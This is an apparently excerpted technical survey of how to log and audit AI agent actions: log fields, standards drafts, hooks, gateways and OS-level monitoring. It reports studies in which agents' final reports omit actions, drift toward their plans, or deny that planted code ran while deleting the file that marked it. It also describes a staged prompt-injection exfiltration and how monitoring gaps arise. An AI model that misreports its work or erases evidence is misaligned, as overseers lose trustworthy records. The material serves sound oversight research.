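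Runtimes sometimes lose log entries. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran the coding agent SWE-agent unmodified and separately recorded what passed between it and the model. In 19 of 28 runs driven by GPT-5.5, SWE-agent's own record lacked tool calls that the model made. If the model sends several calls in one reply, or a call with an argument that SWE-agent doesn't accept, SWE-agent rejects the reply and asks again, saving neither the reply nor the rejection. The rejected calls never ran, so their absence doesn't affect a list of capabilities used, but it leaves a list of capabilities attempted incomplete.

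Across five coding agents, 33 of 365 records had faults that would mislead a reader, and nearly all of the 33 came from SWE-agent. The researchers found the gaps only because they had a second record. Careful reading doesn't seem to be a substitute for one. The researchers made another coding agent, aider, omit a model reply from its record in 14 runs, and asked two models whether each record was a faithful account. Claude Sonnet 5 called seven of the 14 altered records unfaithful, along with five of 13 unaltered ones. DeepSeek V4 Pro called eight of the 14 altered records unfaithful, along with 11 of 14 unaltered ones. The samples are small, but neither model showed any real ability to tell the two kinds apart.

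There is also a theoretical limit on what a monitor can conclude from silence. Kekatos, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Distributed Runtime Verification under Incomplete Evidence*, consider a monitor that collects reports from several machines while an adversary can block or delay messages. They prove that such a monitor cannot have all three of these properties:

- it never gives a false alarm or a false all-clear;
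- it always answers "violation" or "no violation";
- it always answers by a deadline.

If the adversary blocks a machine's report of the event that completes a violation, the monitor will have received the same messages by the deadline as if the event had never happened. Any definite answer would therefore be wrong in one of the two cases. To avoid errors and still meet the deadline, the monitor must be allowed to answer "unknown".

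If entries are numbered, an auditor who has entries 1, 2 and 4 can tell that entry 3 exists or once existed. Numbering doesn't reveal entries lost from the end of the sequence, so the paper has each machine periodically report the highest number it has used. An agent runtime could do much the same by closing each run with an entry that gives the total number of entries. If a machine that could have supplied the missing evidence sends nothing for some period, the monitor cannot soundly conclude that there was no violation.

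Numbering reveals missing entries only if the machine numbers every event, as the proofs assume. SWE-agent recorded nothing when it refused a reply, so numbering its saved entries would have produced a sequence with no gaps. An auditor can detect such omissions only with a record written by something other than the runtime.

Even a second record may not settle what happened. In another invented case in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, the agent's signed log lists three emails, but the mail gateway shows four. The agent may have sent the fourth through a route that wasn't logged, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account.

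The paper also shows that gaps in a log affect findings of breach and compliance differently. One authenticated breach contradicts a claim that every action complied, whatever else is missing. In the invented run, the entry for B's record shows a breach of policy 2 even if the script's activities remain unknown. If that entry had named A instead, a log with every record number would still not prove that the agent followed the policy, because the script might have read someone else's record. Similarly, the results for policies 1 and 3 hold only if the runtime logged every call to the delete and mail tools. When the breach is itself an absence, such as a missing approval, the auditor also needs a complete record of approvals to establish it.

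### Five dimensions and their thresholds

The three measures above belong to a larger framework. *Auditable Agents* sets out five conditions, or dimensions, for a defensible audit:

- **Action recoverability:** the record shows what the agent did. Coverage and fidelity measure this.
- **Lifecycle coverage:** it shows the phases around those actions, such as retries, approvals and handovers to other agents.
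- **Policy checkability:** it settles whether the agent kept the policies. The share of decidable policies measures this.
- **Responsibility attribution:** it connects each action to the agents, tools and people behind it.
- **Evidence integrity:** it is protected against undetected changes.

Lifecycle coverage has two measures, the share of phases the log records and the amount of activity in the phases it omits. A log that omits one phase in ten may leave out a single step or a thousand.

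The paper calls an execution auditable if seven measures, covering all five dimensions, meet thresholds chosen for the deployment. It offers no empirical guidance on where to set them. If a company chose 60% for action coverage and 25% for decidable policies, its log of tool names could meet both thresholds, and the company still could not tell that the agent had read B's record. The thresholds are more informative if the company publishes them with the policies and the steps it counted as relevant.

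The argument for exactly five dimensions is also informal. The paper derives them from the parts of an audit verdict and acknowledges that it does not formally prove they are complete. It has not demonstrated all five together in an audit of one deployed system.

### Policies about purpose, content and harm

Some policies can't be expressed as conditions on log fields. *Auditable Agents* gives the example of a rule that an agent should not disclose information that could identify a customer. A log can show a message's recipient and full text, but someone still has to judge whether a job title and a home town would identify a person.

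One estimate of how common such rules are comes from privacy law. Garg and colleagues translated into formal logic the 84 clauses on sending information in the privacy rule of HIPAA, the US health-records law. They estimated that a computer could settle every condition in 17 of the clauses, and at least 80% of the conditions in another 24. Other conditions, such as whether a hospital believes a death was suspicious, depend on human judgement.

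A log can partly show whether an agent followed a rule about purpose. *On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies* (2011) compares a log with the behaviour that would best serve the permitted purpose. If no optimal plan for that purpose could have produced the logged actions, an auditor may conclude that the agent broke a rule limiting it to the purpose. If such a plan could have produced them, the auditor can't tell whether the agent followed the rule, because the same actions might also have served another purpose. In the invented run, reading B's record contributes nothing to a summary for A, so this method would count it as a breach. But the method assumes that the agent plans competently, and an agent that mistook one customer number for another would produce the same log as one collecting data on B.

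Rules about harm are often harder still to check, because the harm may lie in the wording of a message. Kekatos and colleagues applied their general rules, which require approval before risky types of action, to R-Judge, a collection of agent records that people have labelled safe or unsafe. The rules separated the two groups poorly, flagging 23.6% of the 301 unsafe records and 16.3% of the 270 safe ones. Most of the unsafe records involved leaked private details, misinformation or bad advice, which leave no distinctive pattern of tool calls.

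A language model can check a record against a policy written in ordinary English, so the policy doesn't have to be translated into fields. In *Write Once, Check Many* (Nagarajan, Panesar and colleagues, 2026), a model condensed each run into a ledger of its actions before it saw any policy, then checked policies against the ledger alone. For a rule against emailing addresses that the user hadn't mentioned, the area under the ROC curve was 0.840 with the ledgers, compared with 0.591 when the same model read the full runs. The ledgers worked badly for policies about the content of messages, and when they didn't record who had taken each action.

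That last failure follows the pattern of Proposition 1. The model that writes a ledger must drop details before anyone knows what the policies will be. If the company keeps the ledger and deletes the run, a later policy that depends on a dropped detail will be undecidable.

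## The fields that identify a used capability

Nine kinds of field are enough to identify the capabilities in the invented run, provided that every event has an entry.

### Who acted, and in which run

Each log entry first needs an identifier for its run and another for its parent, the step that caused it. If an agent is working for customers A and C at the same time, a legitimate read of C's record looks like a breach in A's run unless the entries have run identifiers. The parent identifier connects a script's file write to the shell call that started the script.

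These identifiers matter more when several agents share a task. *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (2026) describes a system of five agents, each of which writes its own log, so anyone following a request from one agent to the next has to join the logs. This would be simpler if the agents passed a shared trace identifier with each request.

The second kind of field identifies the agent, its version and the person it is acting for. If two employees use the same agent and it logs in to the database through one shared account, the database's own log records every read under that account. Only an entry that also names the employee shows whose authority the agent was using. The version matters because an update can change an agent's instructions or tools without changing its name.

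### What the agent asked for

A tool's name often doesn't show which capability was used unless the log also records the operation. A company might connect its customer database through one tool that can read, edit and delete records, and an entry with only that tool's name could refer to a lookup or a deletion.

A log needs both the arguments, which the model supplied, and the target resource, which the tool acted on. If the model asks for "the most recent customer", the tool has to work out which record that is, so the argument alone doesn't show that the tool opened customer B's record. The log still needs the argument because the record number alone doesn't show whether the model asked for B or the tool picked the wrong customer.

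### What allowed the action

The fifth kind of field holds the permissions in force at that moment. Companies change permissions, so an auditor who checks the agent's current settings may find that it cannot send outside mail, although it could on the day of the run. The log can list the permissions at the start of the run, add an entry whenever they change, and refer to the list by number instead of repeating it in every entry. The list should cover the accounts that the tools use as well as the runtime's grants, because the two can differ, as they did for deletion in the invented run.

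The log must also record whether an authorisation check allowed the action, denied it or held it for a person to review, which component made the check, and which version of the policy it applied. If the company tightens its mail rules on Tuesday, an auditor needs the version number to judge Monday's mail by the rules that applied then.

An approval is separate from this decision. The policy determines that a message needs approval, and a person then chooses whether to give it. The approval field should name that person and identify the exact message. Otherwise, "allowed" could mean either that someone read the message or that the policy didn't require anyone to.

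### Refused, held and unconfirmed attempts

The last two kinds of field are the result, which the tool reported to the runtime, and the confirmed effect, which the target system recorded. These can differ. For example, if the connection drops just after the mail server accepts a message, the runtime logs a timeout even though the message was sent. An agent that then retries may send it twice.

The decision, the result and the effect together determine whether the agent attempted or exercised a capability.

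| Decision | Result | Effect in the target system | Status of the capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denied by the runtime | never ran | none | attempted |
| Held, and nobody approved it | never ran | none | attempted |
| Allowed by the runtime | refused by the target system | none | attempted |
| Allowed | timed out | found | exercised |
| Allowed | timed out | not checked | attempted, exercise unknown |
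| Allowed | done | found | exercised |
| Allowed | done | not found, in a complete record | attempted, with a false or mistaken result |

The deletion in the invented run belongs in the third row.

The log needs a closing entry for each attempt held for approval. Without one, if the run stops while the agent is waiting for an answer, a reader can't tell whether the person refused, the request expired, or someone approved it later and the mail went out after the run appeared to have ended.

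### The outside mail, written out

This is event 8 from the invented run, first as a log of tool names would record it and then with all nine kinds of field. The details are invented too.

| Field | Coarse entry | Complete entry |
|---|---|---|
| Run and parent | absent | run 5120, step 6, caused by model reply 11 |
| Agent, version and person | absent | account-summary agent 2.3, acting for employee 207 |
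| Tool and operation | send mail | mail tool 1.4, send |
| Arguments and resource | absent | subject "Your usage", body with hash 9c41; to accounts@customer-a.example |
| Permissions in force | absent | list 31, which includes mail outside the company |
| Decision and policy version | absent | held for approval by the runtime under mail policy 7, then released |
| Approval | absent | employee 114 approved the message with hash 9c41 at 10:51 |
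| Result | done | mail server accepted the message at 10:52 |
| Confirmed effect | absent | mail server's entry 88f1: customer A's server took delivery at 10:53 |

A hash is a short code computed from a text, and in practice any change to the text changes the code. (Real hashes are much longer than the one in the table.) The matching hashes here show that the agent sent the text employee 114 had approved, even if the log doesn't contain that text. The confirmed effect shows that the message reached customer A's mail server, but not that anyone at A opened it.

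### From tool call to capability

The complete entry has no field called "capability". Keeping the underlying fields and using a table to work out the capability is safer than having the runtime record a label, because the company can correct the table and apply it again to old entries. If the company later decides to distinguish mail to customers from mail to other outsiders, labels recorded earlier would still group the two together.

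| Tool | Operation | Resource | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record reader | read | any customer record | Read customer records |
| Record deleter | delete | any customer record | Delete customer records |
| Mail | send | an address at the company | Send mail inside the company |
| Mail | send | any other address | Send mail outside the company |
| Web fetcher | fetch | a web address | Fetch from the web |
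| Shell | run | a command | Run shell commands, and possibly others |

The first two rows are simple because the tool's name identifies the capability. Mail is harder because one message can go to both a colleague and a customer, which uses two capabilities. The table therefore has to map each call to a set of capabilities. That set can be wrong when a company address is a mailing list with outside members, because the message will be classified as internal unless someone has looked up the list.

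The table can't show exactly which capabilities an agent used through a general-purpose tool. For a shell, the operation is always "run" and the resource is a command that may start other programs, so the table can give only a lower and an upper limit. The agent used at least the capability to run shell commands, and at most that capability plus everything the shell's account was permitted to do. In the invented run, the script wrote a file and contacted an outside host, so the capabilities used fell between these limits. Entries from the systems that the script touched can raise the lower limit, and tighter permissions on the account reduce the upper one.

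A log can record an agent's action in a browser without showing what the action did. The entry "browser, click, button at position 640, 410" could mean that the agent submitted an order, deleted an account or closed a notice. Recording the page's address and the button's label helps, but the effect of a click depends on the website, and a button labelled "Continue" may complete a payment.

A company could avoid much of this by replacing the browser with narrow tools, such as one that places orders and another that reads order history. The agent would then be unable to use any website that nobody had built a tool for, and access to those websites is often the reason for giving it a browser.

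The mapping should also depend on the tool's version, because an update can change what the same call does. Suppose version 1.4 of the mail tool sends only to the addresses in the call, while version 1.5 also copies every message to an archive run by another firm. A message to a colleague now leaves the company, even though the tool's name, the operation and the recipient are unchanged. If the log contains a version that the table lacks, the call should be marked "unmapped", because reusing the old row could give the wrong capability without any warning. This is harder to do when an outside supplier runs the tool, since the supplier may change its behavior without changing the version number.

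### OpenTelemetry's conventions

OpenTelemetry, an open project for collecting data about running software, has conventions for generative AI that give shared names to the parts of an agent's trace. *Agent observability: what to track first*, from the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), an industry body, describes the basic structure. An `invoke_agent` span is at the top, with `chat` spans for model calls and `execute_tool` spans for tool calls below it. The spans carry details such as token counts, which measure how much text the model processed. The conventions were still experimental in mid-2026, so the names could change, but the major products for storing traces could already read them.

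Structured traces handle run and parent identifiers well, since each span belongs to a trace and can point to its parent. Some agents don't yet have them built in. According to AAIF, the agent Hermes mainly keeps a transcript, and its developers have an open request to add structured traces with stable identifiers.

Recording the contents of prompts and replies is optional. Honeycomb, which sells monitoring software, tells its customers to store them in named fields such as `gen_ai.input.messages` and warns that they may contain personal data. A company that omits these contents to protect its customers' privacy may also lose the arguments of tool calls, such as the recipient of an email.

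Neither description includes a standard field for the permissions in force, the policy version or an approval. Developers can add their own fields to any span, so a company can record all three. But if one company's field is called "approved_by" and another's "reviewer", a program written to audit the first will miss the approvals in the second.

Logs that share a schema can still record different information. *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for multi-agent systems, reports that frameworks differ substantially in which signals they expose, alter or suppress, even when they all use OpenTelemetry. In MAESTRO's list of collected fields, the agent's name has a general OpenTelemetry label, but the tool arguments and responses have labels specific to Google's cloud service.

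### The Agent Audit Trail draft

*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a format specifically for auditing agents. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. The second version is dated 19 August 2026 and expires on 19 February 2027. Sharif intends it to become a standard, but it isn't one, and under its own notice readers should cite it only as "work in progress".

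The draft requires 12 fields in every record, including identifiers for the session and the agent, the agent's version, the type of action, its outcome, and whether the record dates from before, during or after the action. The outcome must be "success", "failure", "timeout", "denied" or "escalated", where "escalated" means that the action went to a person or a more senior agent. Readers can therefore distinguish between a refused deletion, a dropped connection and a held email.

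An optional field records the reason for a denial, with codes such as `CAPABILITY_NOT_GRANTED`. In the invented run, the runtime and the database gave different results for the deletion, so a reader would also need to know which of them produced the code.

Sharif argues that a log written only after an action can't prove that any check took place beforehand. The draft therefore requires a record made before the action for any decision to deny or escalate. In systems that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk, it also requires one for any action that changes something outside the agent, such as sending a message. That rule would cover the mail to A but not reading B's record, which changed nothing. The draft also prohibits labelling a record made after an action as one made before it, but dishonest or faulty software could still do so. A timestamp from an outside authority would be better evidence,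 but the draft makes it optional.

Two field names could mislead an auditor. "Success" means that the agent had permission to proceed if the record was made before the action, and that the action worked if it was made afterwards. Someone who counted successes without checking the timing would count emails as sent when they had only been authorised. The "parent" is the previous record in the session, which may not be the step that caused this one. If the runtime logged something else between the shell call and the script's file write, the file write's parent would be that other record instead of the shell call.

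The draft favours hashes of inputs and outputs for privacy, and doesn't require their text. A company that still has the mail can use the input hash to check that the agent handled it, but can't recover the recipient from the hash if the mail is lost. The details of the action, which vary by type, might include the recipient's address, but the general rule requires only that they contain at least one relevant field.

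IETF's *AgentOps Failure Observability* (2026), another Internet-Draft, adds different fields to the ordinary span, including references to the system's state and evidence that helps separate a failure's origin from its later symptoms. Its purpose is to find failures, so the two drafts overlap but neither replaces the other.

### A product's default setting

The Python Package Index page for *AgentTelemetry* describes an open-source package by Krishna Chaitanya Balusu that adds agent-specific spans to OpenTelemetry. The package has nine kinds of span, including tool calls, guardrails and delegation to another agent, but none for permissions or approvals.

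It offers three levels of detail. The lowest records only the kinds of span, their timing and their status. The default adds information such as model names, token counts and costs. The highest, which the developer has to select, also captures the text of prompts and replies. The sample code for a tool call sets the tool's name and a status of "success". For the outside mail, this code would produce the coarse entry "send mail, done". The highest level should also capture the recipient's address, because the model has to write it in its reply to request the mail. The log would still lack the permissions in force.

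This comparison covers the fields common to all records in the draft, the OpenTelemetry fields that AAIF, Honeycomb and *MAESTRO* describe, and the fields on AgentTelemetry's package page.

| Field | OpenTelemetry conventions | Agent Audit Trail draft | AgentTelemetry by default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run and parent | built in | mandatory, but the parent is the previous record | built in |
| Agent and version | name | both mandatory | name, if the developer sets it |
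| Person the agent acts for | missing | missing | missing |
| Tool and operation | tool calls have their own span | type of action mandatory, details vary | tool name |
| Arguments and resource | optional | optional hash of the input, details vary | missing |
| Permissions in force | missing | missing | missing |
| Decision and policy version | missing | decision mandatory in some cases, version missing | missing |
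| Approval | missing | optional record of a human intervention | missing |
| Result | output optional | mandatory | status |
| Confirmed effect | missing | missing, though an outside component may write a record | missing |

"Missing" means that none of these fields is dedicated to the item, though a developer could add one. The draft has an optional field for the version of a sanctions list but none for the version of the company's own policy.

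The PyPI page also reports that AgentTelemetry detected all eight types of fault in its author's experiments, including endless retries, runaway costs and circular delegation. The eight types do not include using a capability beyond what the task or policy allowed.

### How rarely researchers record permissions

Academic logging systems have a similar gap. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, reviewed 90 studies published between 2024 and August 2026. They compared 16 logging approaches on ten yes-or-no criteria:

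- **Where the approach records:** whole executions, individual calls to models or tools, and communication between agents or components.
- **What it records:** the context of the execution, inputs and results, measurements such as time and cost, the agent's stated reasoning, and permission information.
- **How it records:** with code built into the agent's software, or by intercepting traffic at a boundary such as a gateway.

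Permission information includes granted permissions, access scopes and limits on what an agent may do, but an agent's identity alone doesn't count. In their discussion, Wang and colleagues name only three of the 16 approaches as recording permission information. One, by Mishra and Sharad, links authorisation details to actions across agents and outside tools. Another, by Pathak and Jain, records access-related attributes along with the sending and receiving agents.

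The third is less convincing. As the survey describes it, the system by Kaptein and colleagues keeps execution paths and agent identities so that it can check actions against policies. These help check permissions, but they don't obviously meet the survey's own requirement that the log contain the permission itself, so on a strict reading the count may be two.

The survey left out industrial documentation and papers that introduced a tool without enough technical detail. Its figure of three in 16 therefore applies to research systems and doesn't estimate how many companies record permissions. Meeting all ten criteria also wouldn't guarantee a complete entry, since none of them covers whether the target system confirmed the effect.

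Wang and colleagues attribute the gap to how easily software can observe each kind of information. A runtime has access to inputs, outputs and times as it handles a call, but someone has to deliberately attach a permission to the action. If nobody does, analysts can only guess at it later. Wang and colleagues suggest that researchers remove one kind of record at a time to find out which kinds are needed to answer each question.

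### An experiment in removing fields

In *TelemetrySuffBench*, Zhu and Pu (2026) ran an experiment of this kind with AgentTelemetry. They asked which step had introduced a fault rather than which capability the agent had used, but the fault closely resembles the reading of B's record.

In each test, a simulated agent system had to update a particular record. To create a fault, the researchers replaced the reference to that record at some step with a valid reference to a different one. A later step looked up the reference in a registry, the system updated the wrong record without raising an error, and a final check found the mismatch. The main set had 216 runs with such a fault and 96 without. Five language models then read the traces and had to say whether anything had gone wrong and, if so, where it began.

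With complete traces, the models almost always detected the fault, and four of the five found its origin in at least 84% of cases. Zhu and Pu then reduced the traces to fields with direct equivalents in OpenTelemetry's conventions. The models still detected nearly every fault, but none found the origin in more than 0.5% of cases. In 99% of their answers, they named the update to the wrong record as the origin, but it was a symptom.

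The researchers deliberately chose a conservative set of fields, so this result shows roughly what remains when a company leaves out optional content such as prompts and replies. A company that stored that content might keep the missing reference, so the result doesn't apply to every OpenTelemetry log.

They also removed one group of fields at a time from 144 of the faulty runs. The figures are the percentage of faults whose origin each model found.

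| Model | All fields | Without the registry and source documents | Without the chosen reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 93 | 31 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99 | 66 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 89 | 9 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100 | 31 | 0 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 40 | 21 | 0 |

The zeros result partly from the design. The faulty runs came in pairs with different origins, and the two traces in a pair were identical when the chosen reference was left out. A reader who gave identical traces the same answer could therefore be right on at most half of them. The models did worse because they nearly always attributed the fault to the step that looked up the reference.

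Removing tool inputs, results and changes of state hurt accuracy much less. Accuracy stayed between 81% and 100%, and four of the five models did as well as before or better. But an auditor needs those fields to know which capabilities the agent used, so a company can't use one minimal set of fields for every question.

The faults were artificial, and nearly all came from one mechanism. On 218 real failures from another collection, the models found the decisive step in only 10% to 24% of cases with full traces, and in none after the researchers blanked out the contents.

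The last test checked whether models would name an origin when a trace lacked the field needed to identify it. Zhu and Pu gave the models pairs of identical traces with different origins and told them to answer "insufficient evidence" if they couldn't identify the origin. When the traces contained few fields, no model named one. When the traces were detailed but lacked the deciding information, Claude Opus 5 named an origin anyway in 12.5% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 44.4%, GPT-5.5 in 87.5%, and the other two models every time. An instruction to rule out the alternatives first reduced these rates to 0%, 13.9% and 38.9% for the first three models and made no difference to the other two. It also increased GPT-5.6 Sol's refusals to answer when the evidence was sufficient, from 24.3% to 34.0%.

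## Where agent actions are recorded

Where logging software runs determines what it can record. In the invented run, the shell script started in event 4, wrote a file in event 5 and contacted an outside host in event 6. Five recording points could each record something about the script. The details below are also invented.

| Recording point | Entry about the script |
|---|---|
| The agent's own account | "I compiled A's usage figures and mailed the summary." |
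| A hook in the runtime | run 5120, shell tool, `sh usage.sh`, finished without error |
| A gateway in front of the tools | run 5120, request to run `sh usage.sh`, allowed |
| The operating system | process 7731 ran `sh usage.sh`, wrote `usage.csv` at 10:42 and connected to an outside address |
| The service acted on | whatever the outside host logged, which the company doesn't have |

Only the operating system's entry contains the file write, and that entry has no run number.

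### The agent's own account

An agent usually ends a run with a message describing its work, and the person who set the task may read nothing else. The model writes the message, so the company controls it only through the agent's instructions. If the run crashes before the model writes it, there is no message.

A model can report only the information it receives. In the invented run, the runtime passed the script's output back to the model. If that output didn't mention the outside host and the model hadn't read the script, even an honest report from the agent would have left out the host.

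*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) measured how much coding agents' final reports omit by comparing them with the logged tool calls in 5,115 sessions by working developers. The reports mentioned about one action in eleven. A language model given only the report could recover about a fifth of the log, even when it just had to name the types of action, such as reads and edits.

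The method keeps the first figure low because each claim could match only one action, so "updated the tests" counted once even if the agent had edited ten files. The average session had about 65 tool calls, and the average report made fewer than four claims. Summaries are supposed to be short, so omission isn't a fault in itself, but it means the report can't be used as a list of capabilities used. More worryingly, the further an agent departed from its stated plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan instead of the log.

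Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tried to count false claims, but they drew no conclusions from the result because their model judge had accepted 37 of the 63 claims that a person rejected after checking the same logs.

Agents sometimes make false claims about what code ran. *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026) tested agents in folders where a program would load a planted file in place of the library it needed. Agents mentioned the problem in thirteen final reports, and in three of those they denied that the planted code had run. Independent logs showed that it had run 2, 6 and 19 times in those three trials. Some agents had also deleted or overwritten the file that marked the code's execution, so inspecting the folder afterwards was not a reliable check either, but the file system's log still had the evidence.

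It is less clear how often agents' reports are wrong in ordinary use. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Tang and colleagues of 20,574 coding sessions, in which inaccurate self-reporting made up 22.58% of the episodes where an agent acted against the developer's wishes. This percentage doesn't measure how many sessions contained a false report.

### Hooks in the runtime

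A hook is a point at which the runtime starts another program and passes it a description of what is happening, such as a shell command that is about to run. Elastic's *13 million tool calls* describes a large deployment of hooks. Elastic, which sells search and security software, had given hundreds of developers Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. Elastic wrote a script of about 280 lines and attached it to 13 of Cursor's hooks. In two months, the script recorded over 13 million events from more than 1,100 machines.

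Elastic's existing security software could not have produced this record. The agent runs under the developer's account, in processes that the developer started, so its commands look the same as the developer's own. Cursor calls the hook only when the agent acts, so the hook's record excludes the developer's commands. The agents read files about four times as often as they ran shell commands, although Elastic's engineers had expected commands to be the most common action. Reading a file does not change it, so comparing files before and after a run would have missed most of this activity.

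In the invented run, a hook would supply the script's command line and, when the script finished, its result. It would supply nothing about events 5 and 6, which weren't tool calls.

Cursor's developers decide which events have hooks, and the company using it decides which hooks to use. A developer may also have the rights to change the configuration on their laptop, and can write to the log file until it is sent to the central store. Elastic therefore treats it as a warning when a machine stays active but stops sending events. It also recommends keeping a separate inventory of the machines that have the agent installed.

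Hooks can fail without producing an error. Cursor splits a hook's file path at spaces, so a script stored in a folder with a space in its name never ran. Cursor also reads its hook settings only at startup, so nothing was recorded until the developers restarted it, even though Elastic's deployment software had reported success on every machine. An auditor reviewing the days before the restart would have found no agent activity and no sign of a fault.

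### A gateway in front of the tools

A gateway is a separate program that checks each tool call before the tool runs. It can allow the call, refuse it or hold it for a person to review. Agents built on different runtimes can share one gateway, and a security team can run it without depending on each agent's developers. The gateway records both the request and the decision, so its record is a good source for attempts that never reached a tool.

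Yuan, Su and Zhao (2026), in *AEGIS*, combined a gateway with a hook. Code inside the agent's program catches each tool call in the model's reply, sends the tool's name and arguments to the gateway, and pauses the agent until an answer arrives. The gateway then works in three stages:

1. It extracts every piece of text from the arguments, including text buried in nested structures.
2. It compares the text with 22 patterns associated with known attacks, such as database commands hidden in a search term.
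3. It applies the company's policies and answers "allow", "block" or "pending". A pending call waits up to five minutes for a person.

Aegis added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds over 1,000 consecutive calls, and the delay was at most 23.1 milliseconds for 99% of them. Users would be unlikely to notice this, because a model's reply typically takes between one and 30 seconds. Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a test set, but wrongly flagged 6 of 500 harmless calls (1.2%). All six were database queries whose "or" conditions resembled an attack.

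The delay is the most convincing of these results, though Yuan and colleagues measured it on a local deployment. A gateway in another data centre would add network time, and a call held for review waits until the reviewer decides. The 48 attacks are weaker evidence because the researchers drew them from published techniques, which are the kind a list of attack patterns covers. They acknowledge that new variants might get through. They didn't measure whether the audit log was complete or whether its entries matched what the tools then did.

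Yuan and colleagues state that Aegis covers only calls made through the program that contains its code. In the invented run, it would record the request to run `sh usage.sh` and the decision to allow it, but not the connection the script opened. If the script had queried the customer database directly, the gateway would have missed that too. A gateway's log is complete only for tools that can't be reached any other way, for example because they accept connections only from the gateway.

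The company must also decide what happens to tool calls when the gateway is down. They can wait, which stops the agent's work, or go straight to the tools without being checked or recorded.

### The operating system

The operating system is the first place where the company can record events 5 and 6.

*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small monitoring programs inside the kernel, and needs no changes to the agent. It reads the messages between the agent and the model at the encryption library, where they are in plain text. It also collects kernel events such as opening a file, starting a program or making a connection. It keeps only events from the agent's process and its descendants.

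The researchers timed Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on three tasks, with three runs of each task with AgentSight and three without.

| Task | Without AgentSight | With AgentSight | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understand a code repository | 127.98 s | 132.33 s | 3.4% |
| Write code | 22.54 s | 23.64 s | 4.9% |
| Compile a repository | 92.40 s | 92.72 s | 0.4% |

The average was 2.9%. With only three runs, a difference of a third of a second in a minute and a half could easily be chance, but the overhead appears to be small.

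The researchers also staged an attack in which an agent building a program followed a link to a web page with hidden instructions, then sent the computer's list of user accounts to an outside server. AgentSight captured 521 events, merged them into 37, and passed them to a second language model, which identified the attack. This shows the method can work on a case whose answer the researchers already knew. They don't report how many events it missed or how often it raised false alarms on harmless runs.

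Wong and Chen (2026), in *ExecWeave*, found much higher overhead. Their basic collector increased the running time of three workloads by between 62.3% and 408.8%. It is meant to work on Linux, Windows and macOS, though they tested it only on Linux. It samples the machine at intervals instead of receiving every kernel event, so it doesn't record a process that starts and ends between two samples. The percentages aren't directly comparable with AgentSight's, because Wong and Chen timed fixed computing tasks, while an agent's running time includes waiting for the model, which makes any monitoring overhead a smaller share of the total.

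The operating system's record is also less useful for some events. When the agent read B's record in event 2, the runtime's machine probably logged only traffic to the database server, not the record number inside it. If a supplier runs a tool on its own servers, the company's machines log only the connection to the supplier.

Whoever administers the machine, usually the company, controls this recording point. That control is weaker if the agent runs with administrator rights. If a monitor that only observes fails, the agent keeps working, but the file and network entries are missing.

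### The service acted on

Only the record kept by the service that holds the data can show that the data changed, but for the script, this is the least accessible of the five records. The company can confirm the file write through its operating system because the file is on its own disk. The outside host belongs to someone else. The company may know the address, the time and perhaps the amount of data sent, but only the host's operator can say what the host received and kept. The company would have to ask the operator, who may refuse or may have deleted the log.

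Logs from the company's own services can have gaps too. A database may log changes but not reads unless an administrator turns on read logging. Without it, the database has no record of event 2. If logging fails while the database keeps working, the company has only the tool's report as evidence that a change succeeded.

### Joining the records

The most reliable way to connect these records is to pass identifiers from one component to the next. The runtime creates one identifier for the run and one for each tool call. It sends both to the gateway, which copies them into its log entry and forwards them to the tool. The tool can pass them to the database with its query. For a shell command, the runtime can put the identifiers in an environment variable, a named value that a process normally passes to any process it starts. If the operating system's monitor records that value, its record of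 the file write in event 5 will include the identifier of the run that caused it.

*Agent libOS* (2026) takes this approach inside a single runtime. It stores explicit links from the model's reply to the tool call, then to the permission decision, any human approval and finally the resource. A check lists any missing links. The system isn't designed to cover the rest of the machine, so it wouldn't replace the operating system's record of a script.

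Identifiers are lost wherever software doesn't pass them on, such as when a script leaves a file that an unrelated program picks up later. To address this, *Agent-Warden* (2026) has the kernel mark files that an agent's processes write. In one test scenario that the researchers prepared, another process tried to read a marked file tens of seconds after the agent had finished. Agent-Warden connected the attempt to the agent, but Langfuse, a product that traces activity inside an agent's program, had no entry for it. A mark shows only where the file came from, and doesn't prove that the agent meant another program to read it.

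Without identifiers, an analyst may have to match entries by time. Suppose the agent working for A starts its script at 10:42:00, another agent starts a similar script at 10:42:01, and a file appears at 10:42:02. An analyst who matched the file to the most recent command would blame the second agent, even if the first agent's script wrote it. Wong and Chen warn that accusing the wrong agent can do more damage than marking the entry "unknown".

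Their optional matching method links a logged command to a process only if exactly one process within a limited period fits the command's program and command line. In tests with two matching processes, it made no link when it could observe both, as intended. But when the evidence for one was missing, it linked the command to the other, which may be the wrong process. This can easily happen with a collector that misses short-lived processes. The links are labelled as inferences for this reason, and a company that copies them into a report should keep the label.

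AgentSight uses three clues together to link an event to its cause. It checks whether the process descends from the agent, whether the event follows a model reply within 100 to 500 milliseconds, and whether text in the reply, such as a filename, also appears in the event. Descent is the strongest clue, but it can't distinguish two agents that share a parent process. The time window would miss a script that waits a minute before contacting a host. Zheng and colleagues write that the three clues "definitively establish" what caused an event, but they don't report how many of their links were wrong.

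Relying on clock times also makes it harder to order records from several machines. Agent Mesh, a platform from the software company Solace for running groups of agents, numbers the audit entries from each process, so their order within that process is certain. According to Solace's *Managing Audit and Compliance*, the order across processes depends on clock times. Agent Mesh's audit entries also lack the trace identifier included in its other logs, so operators have to match the two using a task identifier.

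When two agents share a database account, an analyst has little besides timing to tell their actions apart. If both were running when a record was read, the analyst can't tell from their start and finish times which one read it. Giving each agent its own account would solve this, as would passing a run identifier with each query.

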